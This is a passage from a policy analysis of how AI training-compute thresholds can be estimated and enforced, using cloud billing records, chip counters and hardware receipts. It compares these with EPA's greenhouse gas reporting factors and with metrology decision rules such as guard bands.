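|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, times of access | Yes |
| Billing | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes |
| Cluster | Power, network traffic between machines | Yes |
| Individual machine | Activity of the chips and their memory | Some do |
| The work itself | Code, training data, model settings | No |

Billing records are the strongest evidence of hardware time. Heim and colleagues consider them very difficult or impossible for a customer to falsify, because the provider creates them. The records list the number of chips and hours, from which the provider can calculate the maximum number of operations the customer could have performed.

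Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 50 days, or 12 million GPU-hours. At full speed the chips could perform 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in BF16 or 8.5 × 10²⁵ in FP8. Both figures are below California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the provider can tell, without knowing the chips' utilisation, that the customer could not have trained a model above the threshold on those chips alone.

The same records cannot show that the customer exceeded the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% utilisation in BF16, the chips would perform 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the customer could have used them for one training run, for twenty smaller ones or for serving a finished model. The total is therefore an upper limit on any single run. Network records can lower the limit, since unconnected chips are unlikely to have worked on the same run.

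The limit is a true upper bound only if the provider assumes the chips run at full speed. Heim and colleagues' simplest method instead multiplies by an assumed average utilisation, so the true figure can exceed the estimate. The estimate is sensitive to that assumption, as one of their examples shows: they write that reaching 10²⁶ operations takes about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With the BF16 peak, those inputs give 1.6 × 10²⁶, and 22% utilisation would be enough to reach 10²⁶.

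It also covers only one provider's chips, and a developer may train a model in several places, so Heim and colleagues recommend recording each customer's maximum computing rate as well as the total computation. A customer that uses a very large cluster for two weeks may stay below the threshold at that provider but still deserve a closer look.

### Telling training from other work

To estimate the FLOP used in one training run, the provider would need to know which hours went into it. Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to leave a recognisable pattern, with tens of thousands of chips working at a steady rate, regular traffic between them and little communication with the internet. They cite classifiers, trained on a public set of more than 3,000 jobs, that identified with 95% accuracy which of ten model designs a job was using.

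They doubt that such results would hold in a commercial data centre, where hardware and software vary more. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each false alarm led to a report to the government. A provider could reduce the number of false reports by asking customers to declare what they were doing and investigating only when a declaration seemed to conflict with the readings.

Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests this on a wider range of work. They collected more than 1,400 records from 93 training workloads, 40 that ran a finished model, and 19 unrelated to machine learning. Their training set deliberately included 59 workloads that looked like something else, and Kimpson and colleagues note that classifiers of this kind lose accuracy on such cases. Rahman and Tajdari use readings that do not slow the chips down. WAVE, an alternative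 they describe, recognised running models with 87–93% accuracy but added 1,200–5,300% to the computing time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours.

A classifier identifies the kind of work but not its size. Billing records put an upper bound on everything the customer did, and the classifier could narrow that to an upper bound on training. The provider would still need a measured utilisation to estimate the FLOP.

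### The 2024 proposal for provider reporting

Heim and colleagues wanted providers to act as intermediaries between developers and the government, much as banks do under money-laundering rules. When they wrote, Executive Order 14110 was in force, but nobody was responsible for checking the training runs that developers reported under it.

Their proposal would have extended identity checks to domestic customers who rent enough hardware to train the most advanced models. Providers would record these customers' use and compare it with what the developers reported. To protect confidential information, a provider could notify the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. With new legal powers, the government could also tell a provider to pause a run that exceeded its approved compute.

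The proposal is weakest where the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners, because both benefit from fast progress and so have a reason to agree on a false report. Google trains models in its own data centres, and Heim and colleagues also point to the ties between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon. They suggest spot checks, protection for whistleblowers, a register of advanced chips and possibly licences for providers. These measures would help, but they would require the government to do some of the checking itself.

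### What has followed

The proposal lost its federal basis when President Trump revoked the order, and the California and New York laws do not cover compute providers. In Europe, Erben and colleagues argued in 2025 that providers might be able to verify usage without seeing proprietary information, but the AI Act's threshold still relies on the developer's notification.

The United States has since returned to cloud access, this time to close a gap in its export controls. Until November 2026, those controls did not stop a data centre from renting chips to a foreign company that could not legally import them, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to give certain foreign companies a large amount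 of compute. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million TPP (the export-control measure of a chip's rated performance), or about 758 H100s. The rule adds up capacity across data centres that work as a unit, and gives those already serving such customers 90 days to get a licence. It also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

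Data-centre operators now have a strong reason to find out who owns their customers and how much capacity each can use, which resembles the first part of Heim and colleagues' proposal. But the rule doesn't require anyone to estimate training compute, and its threshold is far too low to serve as a substitute. At 40% utilisation in BF16, 758 H100s would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶.

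### Activity counters on the chip

A provider or developer with access to the machines can read counters built into each chip. The most familiar figure, which Nvidia's software calls GPU utilisation, is the share of time the chip was running any program. It can stay near 100% while the chip performs few operations. The V100 experiment used an 80% cut-off on this figure to select busy workloads, so the chips may not have reached 80% of peak throughput.

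Pedersen and colleagues use a more informative counter, which records how much of the time the tensor cores are active, and combine it with the clock speed. If the tensor cores of an H100 are active in half of all cycles, and the clock averages 74% of its maximum, as it did in one of their tests, the chip is working at

0.5 × 0.74 ≈ 37% of its peak

This method needs no access to the training code and gives a percentage whatever number format the training run uses, but converting that percentage into FLOP requires knowing the format.

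A counter records every operation a chip executes, including the repeated passes, evaluations and failed experiments that the European Commission lets developers leave out. It misses work that counts towards the legal total but ran on other chips, such as generating synthetic data. Even an accurate count for one cluster could therefore be higher or lower than the legal total.

Measuring some of these differences requires information that only the developer has. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that outsiders can measure hardware utilisation (HFU) more easily than model utilisation (MFU), because MFU depends on how many tokens the model processed. It adds that nobody knows how closely power use follows HFU, especially when an operator wants to mislead the inspector.

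Trust is a separate problem, because the developer may control the machine that reports the counters. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) assume that both the chip and its host computer may be untrustworthy. They look for signs of heavy use in how the chip responds to computing tasks. Their measurements could help show that a chip is in use, but they give only statistical signs of activity, not a total in FLOP.

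### Records that follow the model

Another approach uses snapshots of the model's weights as evidence. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the weights held in their memory. The developer would keep records of the training run, and inspectors could later check whether those records explained the snapshots. Tracking chips from the factory would make it harder to train on hardware that inspectors did not know about.

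*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) goes further, proposing that the hardware count the operations behind each model. A secure processor beside each chip would record how much computation went into each intermediate result and send that record along with the result as a "receipt". Inspectors could trace the receipts back to the random numbers from which training started and add up the FLOP. This sum would match a legal definition of training compute more closely than a cluster-wide total would, because it would leave out computation that never influenced the final weights.

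The companion study, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), estimates that a log covering a million sources would need only about 30 megabytes. The processor could count operations with the chip's counters, by examining the code it runs, or by estimating from power, so the accuracy of the receipts would depend on the measurements described earlier. Data from outside the system is harder to handle, because earlier computation may have produced it. The study suggests recording the amount of outside data and a digital fingerprint of it. An inspector could then see that a model had learned from such data, but would need a receipt from wherever it was produced to know how many FLOP to add.

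## Greenhouse gas reporting: a threshold with conversion factors fixed by rule

A law can fix the factor for converting hardware-hours to FLOP and require everyone to use it. The United States has done this for greenhouse gases since 2010. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, many industrial facilities must report if they emit at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. No instrument measures that total, so facilities calculate it from fuel records and other data, often with factors listed in the regulation.

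Congress created the program in its spending law for 2008, and more than 8,000 emitters and suppliers have reported under it, according to EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026).

### Who has to report

Facilities in some industries must report whatever their total. Others report only at 25,000 tonnes or more, a group in which EPA (2018) includes petroleum and natural gas systems. A facility outside both groups may still have to report because of the fuel it burns. According to eCFR's *General Provision*, the online text of the regulation, it must do so if its combustion emissions reach 25,000 tonnes and its burners have a combined rated capacity of at least 30 million Btu an hour. (A Btu, or British thermal unit, is a unit of heat.)

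A facility below the capacity limit could hardly reach the emissions threshold even if it burned coal at full power all year, and it can skip the emissions calculation. Burners rated at 30 million Btu an hour produce at most 262,800 million Btu in a year. To emit 25,000 tonnes from that much heat, the fuel would have to release 95 kg of carbon dioxide per million Btu, about as much as coal does. The two thresholds in Executive Order 14110 were not matched in this way, since a cluster too small to report could still train a reportable model.

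### From fuel to carbon dioxide

The simplest method multiplies the amount of fuel by two default values:

CO₂ = fuel burned × heat content × emission factor

For ethanol, EPA's *Table C–1* gives a heat content of 0.084 million Btu per gallon and an emission factor of 68.44 kg of carbon dioxide per million Btu. A plant that burns five million gallons therefore emits

5,000,000 × 0.084 × 68.44 ≈ 28.7 million kg, or 28,700 tonnes

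The regulation's threshold excludes carbon dioxide from burning biomass and emissions from research and development activities. It includes the methane and nitrous oxide from burning biomass, as well as carbon dioxide that a plant captures and sends elsewhere, even though that gas has not entered the air. As with training compute under the EU's rules, the legal total depends on what the rules include and exclude as well as on what physically happened.

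### From other gases to carbon dioxide equivalent

The other conversion puts different gases on one scale. A gas's global warming potential is the warming that one tonne of it causes over 100 years, relative to one tonne of carbon dioxide. The facility multiplies the mass of each gas by its listed potential and adds up the results.

CustomsMobile's *Table A-1 to Subpart A of Part 98*, a copy of the official list, gives conversion factors of 28 for methane, 265 for nitrous oxide and 23,500 for sulphur hexafluoride, a gas that insulates electrical equipment. The 25,000-tonne threshold is therefore equivalent to 893 tonnes of methane, 94 tonnes of nitrous oxide or just over one tonne of sulphur hexafluoride.

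EPA has changed the value for methane twice. EPA's *What is the GWP for methane that is used for this rule?* (2012), a help page that the agency later updated, describes the change from 21 to 25 in November 2013. EPA's *Revisions of Global Warming Potential Values for the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2024) describes the latest change, from 25 to 28. The table applies all three values to an oil and gas facility that emits 950 tonnes of methane every year and no other greenhouse gas.

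| Emissions in | Listed value for methane | 950 tonnes count as | Methane needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | 21 | 19,950 tonnes | 1,190 tonnes |
| 2013–2023 | 25 | 23,750 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |
| 2024 onwards (2025 for new reporters) | 28 | 26,600 tonnes | 893 tonnes |

The facility was below the threshold for 15 years and has been above it since January 2025, although its emissions never changed.

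A facility that becomes subject to the program only because EPA amended the table does not have to report for the year in which the agency publishes the amendment. It must start collecting data on 1 January of the next year. For the first three months, it may use supplier data or engineering calculations where it can't yet reasonably take the required measurements.

A revision can also lower a facility's total. The 2024 revision cut the value for nitrous oxide from 298 to 265, which lowered the carbon dioxide equivalent of 90 tonnes of the gas from 26,820 tonnes to 23,850. But a facility that drops below the threshold must keep reporting until it has stayed below 25,000 tonnes for five years in a row, or below 15,000 for three. This keeps facilities near the threshold from moving in and out of the program every year.

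### What a listed factor settles

Once the law fixes the conversion factor, the owner and the agency can disagree only about the inputs. The owner of the example facility could argue that it emitted 880 tonnes of methane instead of 950, which would bring the total down to 24,640 tonnes and below the threshold. But a claim that EPA should have used a factor of 25 instead of 28 would have to be made in the rulemaking in which EPA revises the table, where the outcome applies to everyone.

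The science remains uncertain, and further research may again change the listed value for methane, which has risen by a third since the first version of the table. The value also depends on the convention of measuring warming over 100 years. Over 20 years, methane's potential would be roughly three times as high, because the gas breaks down much faster than carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere. EPA deals with these questions once for the whole country, so a facility only has to look up the number.

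EPA lists default global warming potentials for gases that have no peer-reviewed value, so the calculation still covers new chemicals that nobody has studied.

When EPA raised the conversion factor for methane, it did not make facilities recalculate their reports for 2010 to 2012. The totals in those reports therefore aren't directly comparable with later ones. However, each report also gives the mass of each gas, so anyone can recalculate the total with the current factors. This would be impossible if facilities had reported only the converted total.

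### Replacing defaults with measurements

EPA gives facilities four methods, which it calls tiers, for calculating carbon dioxide emissions from fuel. The tiers differ in how much the facility has to measure.

| Tier | What the facility determines for itself | What it takes from the regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amount of fuel | Heat content and emission factor |
| 2 | Amount of fuel and its heat content | Emission factor |
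| 3 | Amount of fuel and its carbon content | No default for the fuel |
| 4 | Carbon dioxide concentration and gas flow in the chimney | No default for the fuel |

Tier 3 works because burning 12 tonnes of carbon produces 44 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a ratio that follows from the weights of the atoms. Tier 4 measures the gas continuously as it leaves the chimney.

A facility can't always choose the easiest tier, because the choice depends on the size of the unit and the fuel, according to EPA's *Subpart C Methodologies* (2017). Refineries and petrochemical plants that burn fuel gas may use the defaults only under set conditions and must otherwise use Tier 3 or 4, according to FindLaw's *Table C–1 to Subpart C of Part 98*. Certain pulp mills may choose to replace Tier 1 with Tier 2 or 3 if they meet the monitoring requirements, according to the text at CustomsMobile.

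The test for whether a facility has to report is looser, because the owner may use any of the four tiers to calculate its emissions. If Tier 1 gives 24,600 tonnes and Tier 3 gives 25,400, the owner can apparently use the lower figure and stay out of the program. The legal total can therefore depend on the method even when the law fixes every factor. The problem is probably small, because the tiers should give similar results for ordinary fuels.

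No tier lets a facility replace the global warming potential with its own figure. The facility's measurements would be irrelevant, since a tonne of methane has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it. But the carbon content of a fuel varies between supplies, so it makes sense to let a facility measure it.

### Records and checks

Facilities must keep the data and calculations behind each report for three years, or five if they have to use EPA's verification software. They also need a written monitoring plan that names the positions responsible for collecting the data and explains how staff maintain the instruments. A representative of the owner signs each report.

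Most flow meters must read within 5% of a reference value when the facility calibrates them. If a meter fails, its data are invalid from that hour until it passes, and the facility must fill the gap by a set procedure. These rules limit the error in one input to the emissions total, but not in the total itself.

Fuel billing meters are exempt from calibration if the supplier and the facility have no common owner, presumably because a buyer and a seller with opposing interests will notice a wrong bill. The same reasoning supports using a cloud provider's invoices as evidence of GPU-hours, unless the provider and the developer are partners.

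A facility that discovers a substantive error has 45 days to submit a corrected report. If EPA points out an error, the facility has 45 days to correct it or show that the report was right. EPA may audit facilities and use any other credible evidence to check them.

These duties apply only to facilities that must report. An owner who wrongly concludes that a plant emits 24,000 tonnes sends EPA nothing to review. The EU's notification rule for AI models has the same gap.

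### The program in 2026

The regulation is still in force, but no annual reports came due in 2026. In September 2025 EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 of the program's 47 source categories, arguing that the program has "no material impact" on the agency's core mission. EPA then moved the deadline for reports on 2025 emissions from 31 March to 30 October 2026. On 8 October it postponed the deadline again, to 10 March 2027, while it considers comments on the proposal. About 8,200 large emitters must report, according to E&E News' *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*.

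The facility with 950 tonnes of methane has therefore had to collect data since January 2025 without yet having to file a report.

*With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*, an account by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, notes that many industry commenters asked EPA to keep at least part of the program. Some states are expanding their own reporting rules. The dispute is about whether the federal government should collect the data at all. Fixed conversion factors make a threshold easier to apply, but a government that no longer wants the threshold can still drop it.

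### A fixed factor for GPU-hours

A law on training compute could copy this approach with a table that assigns each type of chip a fixed number of FLOP per hour. If the table listed an H100-hour as 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the result at 40% utilisation in BF16, a run of 7.0 million H100-hours would count as 10²⁵ FLOP by definition. The listed value would bind every developer, unlike the 50% utilisation that the European Commission assumed in its examples. Disputes would be limited to the type of chip, the number of hours and which work belonged to the run.

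A regulator could also handle changes to the table as EPA does. New values would apply only to later training runs, chips missing from the table would get a default value, and developers would report their hours separately for each type of chip so that the regulator could redo the conversion.

The comparison fails for utilisation, which depends on the developer's choices. An owner can't make a tonne of methane warm the planet less, but a developer can get more operations out of each hardware-hour. If the rule assumed 40% utilisation, a run that achieved 60% and counted as 10²⁵ FLOP would actually perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. The law would therefore limit hardware-hours in practice, even though it stated its threshold in FLOP.

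Utilisation is more like an emission factor than a global warming potential, because it varies from site to site, as emission factors do. But utilisation varies threefold, while the highest emission factor among the liquid biofuels in EPA's table (vegetable oil) is only 19% above the lowest (ethanol).

That spread would also make it risky to let developers choose between the default and a measurement. With a default of 40%, a developer that achieved 25% would submit its measurements and one that achieved 60% would use the default. Each would report the lower figure, so the regulator would consistently undercount compute. A facility owner can do the same with EPA's tiers when testing whether it has to report, but gains far less.

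Chips also change much faster than gases. EPA's current value for methane comes from a scientific assessment that was already about a decade old in 2024, but the delay did little harm because methane itself had not changed. By contrast, the BF16 peak of Nvidia's training chips rose sevenfold from the A100 to the B300, over roughly five years. A table of chips would need new entries almost every year. Old entries would also need revision, because better software can raise utilisation on hardware already in use.

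If EPA misclassifies a factory one year, the agency can correct the mistake the next, when the factory will probably emit a similar amount. But a large training run happens once, and the developer may release the model before anyone finds the error.

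## When a threshold with an inexact conversion can be enforced

A regulator can enforce a compute threshold against most developers without an exact conversion, because most models are far above or far below the threshold. Enforcement is harder for models close to it. The difficulty depends on who chooses the conversion factors and how the law treats a model whose estimated compute could fall on either side.

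### The cases compared

The table includes two US federal limits that are no longer in force and one proposal that no company has adopted.

| Threshold | Unit | Who chooses the factors | Tolerance | Who can check | What follows from crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | FLOP | Developer | 30% | European Commission, from the developer's records | Notification and extra duties, which the developer can contest |
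| California's SB 53 | Operations | Developer | None | No outside body has routine access | Public reports, plus a safety framework for large developers |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters (revoked) | Peak operations per second | Chip maker, through its data sheet | None | Government, from the number of chips | Report to the government |
| AI Diffusion Rule, country caps (rescinded) | Total processing performance | Chip maker and government | None | Government, from purchase orders | Government normally refuses further licences |
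| Dean and Larsen's proposal | Share of H100-equivalent hours | Company, which publishes its ratios | Published error rate | Outside auditor | Company has broken its own cap |
| EPA greenhouse gas reporting | Tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent | EPA, with some measurements by the facility | 5% for most flow meters, none for the total | EPA | Annual report |

Under the two federal limits and EPA's program, the company could not choose the factor that mattered most. This made those thresholds easier to apply, but the federal limits did so by rating hardware and ignoring how it was used. The two laws that count training operations let the developer choose the factors, and the developer has a reason to prefer a low total.

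### The band of doubt

The European Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, the true total is within 30% of it. For an estimate E, the true total could then be anywhere from 0.7E to 1.3E. The model is certainly below 10²⁵ FLOP only if 1.3E is below that figure, and certainly above it only if 0.7E is above it. The two limits are

10²⁵ ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.77 × 10²⁵

10²⁵ ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43 × 10²⁵

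If an estimate of a model's training compute could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, an estimate between 0.5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is not precise enough to establish which side of a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold the model is on.

The last column of the next table gives a rough estimate of how many models would fall within each band. It assumes 100 models spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP, so each tenfold range contains the same number.

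| Possible error in the estimate | Certainly below 10²⁵ if the estimate is under | Certainly above 10²⁵ if the estimate is over | Models in between, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 × 10²⁵ | 1.11 × 10²⁵ | 3 |
| 30% | 0.77 × 10²⁵ | 1.43 × 10²⁵ | 9 |
| Assumed utilisation of 40%, true value 20–60% | 0.67 × 10²⁵ | 2.00 × 10²⁵ | 16 |
| Factor of two | 0.50 × 10²⁵ | 2.00 × 10²⁵ | 20 |

Small models are more common than large ones, so the true share near 10²⁵ is probably lower. If the training compute of a company's largest model grows four- to fivefold a year, the company also spends only about five months in the 30% band and about a year in the factor-of-two band. A company that releases one such model a year would have at most one or two in either band.

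The bands are only as reliable as the assumed error. Converting DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours with the FP8 peak and 50% utilisation gave three times the operation count calculated from its design. A factor-of-two band would have understated that error, although the estimate of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would still have fallen in the doubtful range.

Developers also choose the size of a run, and they know the threshold. A company planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could train on 14% fewer tokens and finish at 0.95 × 10²⁵, probably with little loss of capability. If the extra duties are burdensome enough, models will cluster just below the threshold, where it is hardest to tell from an estimate whether a run crossed it. The table assumes an even spread, so it would then understate the problem.

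### Proof from GPU-hours alone

An inspector who knows only the type of chip and the hours used can still establish that some models fall below the threshold. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so reaching the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP takes at least 2.8 million H100-hours in BF16. If the developer might have used FP8, the minimum is 1.4 million hours. A company that rented 1,000 H100s for eight weeks used 1.34 million hours, so it could show with an invoice, without estimating utilisation, that it stayed below the threshold.

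The safe number of hours falls with each generation of chips. It is 8.9 million for A100s and 1.2 million for B300s, both in BF16, and would be about 200,000 if a developer could train entirely in the B300's 4-bit format.

The proof depends on four assumptions:

- The records cover every chip whose work the law counts.
- The inspector has identified the chips correctly, and none ran faster than its data sheet allows.
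- The developer used no number format faster than the one in the calculation.
- The law counts only operations that the chips perform, and not multiplications by zero that they skip.

The first is the hardest to establish. If a company spends 100,000 H100-hours adapting Llama 3.1 405B, its invoice will be far below the limit. But the European Commission also counts the compute used to produce any weights the company starts from, here about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The invoice would also omit the compute used to generate training data on another provider's chips.

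No number of hours can prove that a model is above the threshold, because utilisation has no useful minimum. Even Llama's hours could in principle correspond to a total below 10²⁵ FLOP, but only if an extraordinary amount of chip time was wasted. To prove that a run exceeded the threshold, the inspector needs evidence of the computation itself, such as token counts or readings from the chips.

GPU-hours are therefore more useful to a developer trying to show that it is exempt than to a regulator trying to show that the developer is not. Erben and colleagues propose a similar use for cloud records, for legal reasons. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, which makes it difficult for the EU to demand records from their operators, so they suggest letting developers obtain the records voluntarily as proof of compliance. Small developers would have good reason to do this, but a developer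 that had secretly crossed the threshold would not.

### Decision rules from metrology

Inspectors who test scales or water samples also have to apply exact limits to inexact measurements. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide known as JCGM 106, sets out rules for doing this. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) wrote it, and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), which works to harmonise countries' measurement rules, republished it.

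Under *simple acceptance*, the inspector compares the measured value with the limit and ignores the uncertainty. The guide also calls this "shared risk", because an error can hurt either side. If the measured value is almost exactly at the limit, the decision has about a 50% chance of being wrong.

The inspector can instead leave a margin, called a guard band, between the legal limit and the value that triggers action. *Guarded acceptance* puts the margin on the safe side of the limit, so a product passes only if it is clearly within the rules. *Guarded rejection* puts it on the other side, so the inspector acts only on clear evidence of a violation. In the guide's example of guarded rejection, police enforce a speed limit of 100 km/h with a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue a ticket only if the radar reads 107 km/h or more.

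Suppose a developer used 6.3 million H100-hours in BF16 and estimates a utilisation of 40%, which gives 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model is above the threshold if the real utilisation was more than about 45%. To attach probabilities to this, we have to decide what a 30% margin means, because the Commission does not say how often the true total should fall within it. Assume that it does so 95% of the time and that the errors follow a normal distribution. The standard uncertainty is then about 15% of the estimate, or 0.135 × 10²⁵, and the distance to the threshold is

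(1.0 − 0.9) ÷ 0.135 ≈ 0.74 standard uncertainties

This gives a 23% chance that the model is above the threshold. If the 95% range were a factor of two instead of 30%, that chance would rise to about 38%.

| Rule | Regulator treats the model as above 10²⁵ if the estimate exceeds | Result for an estimate of 0.9 × 10²⁵ | Who bears more of the risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded acceptance | 0.77 × 10²⁵ | Above | Developer |
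| Simple acceptance | 1.00 × 10²⁵ | Below | Shared |
| Guarded rejection | 1.43 × 10²⁵ | Below | Public |
| Guarded rejection at 99.9% | 1.86 × 10²⁵ | Below | Public |

The last row applies the standard from the speeding example. The police need a margin of only 7 km/h because their radar is accurate. A regulator with a 15% standard uncertainty would have to ignore any training run up to almost twice the legal threshold.

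Shifting the limit reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In another example from OIML, a machine makes 100 electrical resistors, of which 10 do not meet the specification. The manufacturer inspects them all and sets its limits slightly inside the specification. It catches 9 of the 10 bad resistors but also rejects 7 of the 90 good ones. Rejecting a good resistor is like requiring a developer to evaluate and report on an AI model the law was not meant to cover.

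Better measurement reduces both errors. If the developer measured its utilisation and cut the margin from 30% to 10%, guarded acceptance would allow estimates up to 0.91 × 10²⁵, and the model at 0.9 × 10²⁵ would pass under every rule in the table. Guarded acceptance therefore gives the developer a reason to measure carefully, which may be the best practical argument for it. Under guarded rejection, the developer has a reason to keep the estimate vague, because that makes the regulator less able to act.

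Neither the EU nor California uses a guard band. The EU's rule resembles simple acceptance with a cap on the uncertainty, which OIML describes as the usual precaution. California's rule is simple acceptance without the cap.

### Four ways to write the law

A stated tolerance, such as the EU's 30% margin, sets how accurate a developer's method must be but does not move the threshold. So the developer in the example has no duty to notify, and reports 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP if asked.

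The EU's wording is weak because it requires only that the true total be within 30% of the reported figure. Read literally, it would let a provider that believes its model took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP report 0.95 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold, because 0.95 × 1.3 is 1.235. A court would probably not accept that as an honest estimate, but the Commission could remove the doubt by asking for the provider's single most likely value.

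It is also unclear how far the margin protects a provider whose estimate was honest but too low. The AI Act refers to the computation used and mentions no margin. The margin comes from guidelines that do not bind the courts. According to the European Commission, a provider that fails to notify when required may be fined, and the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. An honest error within 30% might excuse the provider from the fine, but not necessarily from the duties.

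The law could fix the number of FLOP per hour for each chip, in a table like EPA's for gases. This would remove doubt about whether a developer had crossed the threshold, because each case would depend only on the hours used, which invoices can prove. If the table assumed 40% utilisation in BF16, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would equal 7.0 million H100-hours. The developer with 6.3 million would be below it even if its logs showed 60% utilisation and a true total of 1.35 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

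The EU already presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and the provider can try to prove that it does not. This procedure does not help resolve doubts about the FLOP count, because a provider enters it only after reporting a count above the threshold.

A law could apply the same idea to the count by presuming that chips ran at 60% of their peak, the top of the usual range, unless the developer proves a lower figure. The developer in the example would start with a presumed total of 1.35 × 10²⁵ FLOP and would have to show that its utilisation was below 45%. Nearly every developer would have a reason to submit measurements, because only one that exceeded 60% would gain by withholding them. If the presumed figure were 40%, any developer with higher utilisation would gain by accepting it. The developer, which has the logs, would also bear the burden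 of proof. The regulator would still need to learn the hours from someone and check that the submitted logs were genuine.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that a threshold should serve as a filter that prompts further scrutiny rather than as an end in itself. A law could require a short report from any developer whose estimate exceeds half the threshold, and impose heavier duties or penalties only when evidence shows that the model exceeds the full threshold. If estimates are wrong by at most a factor of two, every model truly above 10²⁵ FLOP would have an estimate above 5 × 10²⁴, so an honest developer could not miss the trigger. Under the four assumptions given earlier, a trigger of 1.4 million H100-hours would do the same without an estimate of utilisation.

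The developer in the example would file its hours, token count and method, and would have no other duties unless the regulator found evidence of a higher total. This combines guarded acceptance for the report with guarded rejection for the penalty, which is appropriate because an unnecessary form is a much smaller burden than an unjustified fine. Some totals would also be too close to the lower trigger to classify with certainty, but a mistake there would matter much less.

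More developers would have to report, and some of them might be small. The same law article describes a 2024 US proposal with similar tiers. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act would have required registration and benchmark results for models trained with less compute, and a safety plan and permit for those trained with more.

The EU already has part of this design. Erben and colleagues point out that every provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not the model poses systemic risk, must document the computational resources it used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption, and must give these records to the AI Office on request. The indicative threshold for a general-purpose model is 10²³ FLOP, one hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission could therefore ask our developer for its records even though the developer never notified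 it. The EU doesn't require automatic reports, however, so an official has to know which developer to ask.

The low trigger seems the most practical of the four designs for FLOP thresholds, and a high presumed utilisation would strengthen it. The regulator can start asking questions under either one without knowing the exact total.

### Enforcement so far

No regulator or court is publicly known to have penalised a developer over a compute figure or ruled on how to calculate one. The first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules concerns incidents at AI companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

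The lack of cases is weak evidence either way. The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and a developer that quietly undercounted would not appear in any public record.

If a dispute reaches court in an ordinary US civil case, the claimant has to show that a fact is more likely than not, a standard of proof close to simple acceptance. California's Attorney General might therefore succeed with a sound estimate only slightly above 10²⁶ operations. It could be harder to persuade the court that the estimation method was sound, since the law does not specify one.

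Courts may also use training compute where no threshold applies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that a judge in a negligence case could treat it as one sign that a developer should have foreseen a harm, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. A rough estimate, such as 2.2 to 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama, supports that argument about as well as an exact count would.

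### How much the error matters

Training compute is itself a rough guide to what a model can do, which is a good reason to think conversion errors are harmless. The same law article cites research that about every nine months, better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling the compute budget would. It adds that many techniques applied after pre-training improve capabilities as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could easily be more capable than an older one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵. Because these differences are so large, a conversion error of 30% or even a factor of two has little effect on how well the threshold identifies dangerous models. Erben and colleagues add that the EU's classification need not be perfect, because the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

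This argument is persuasive as a defence of the policy but less so in a dispute with one developer, where the question is whether the model crossed the threshold. It doesn't matter there that the threshold could reasonably have been set elsewhere.

A determined developer could exploit the inexact conversion. Suppose a model took 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and the developer reports 0.95 × 10²⁵. The regulator takes the GPU-hours from billing records, assumes a typical utilisation and gets 1.9 × 10²⁵. The developer replies that its utilisation was half the typical value. Erben and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty here, which is that two methods applied honestly can give results that differ by a factor of two, so the gap does not prove fraud. The developer could do this with every new model that takes less than twice the threshold.

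They also suggest that a regulator could estimate the hours from the energy used in training, or infer the compute from benchmark scores and investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. The benchmark test would flag many innocent developers, because a better algorithm or a good teacher model produces the same pattern as an understated FLOP count. The test could help a regulator choose whom to question, but it could hardly support a penalty.

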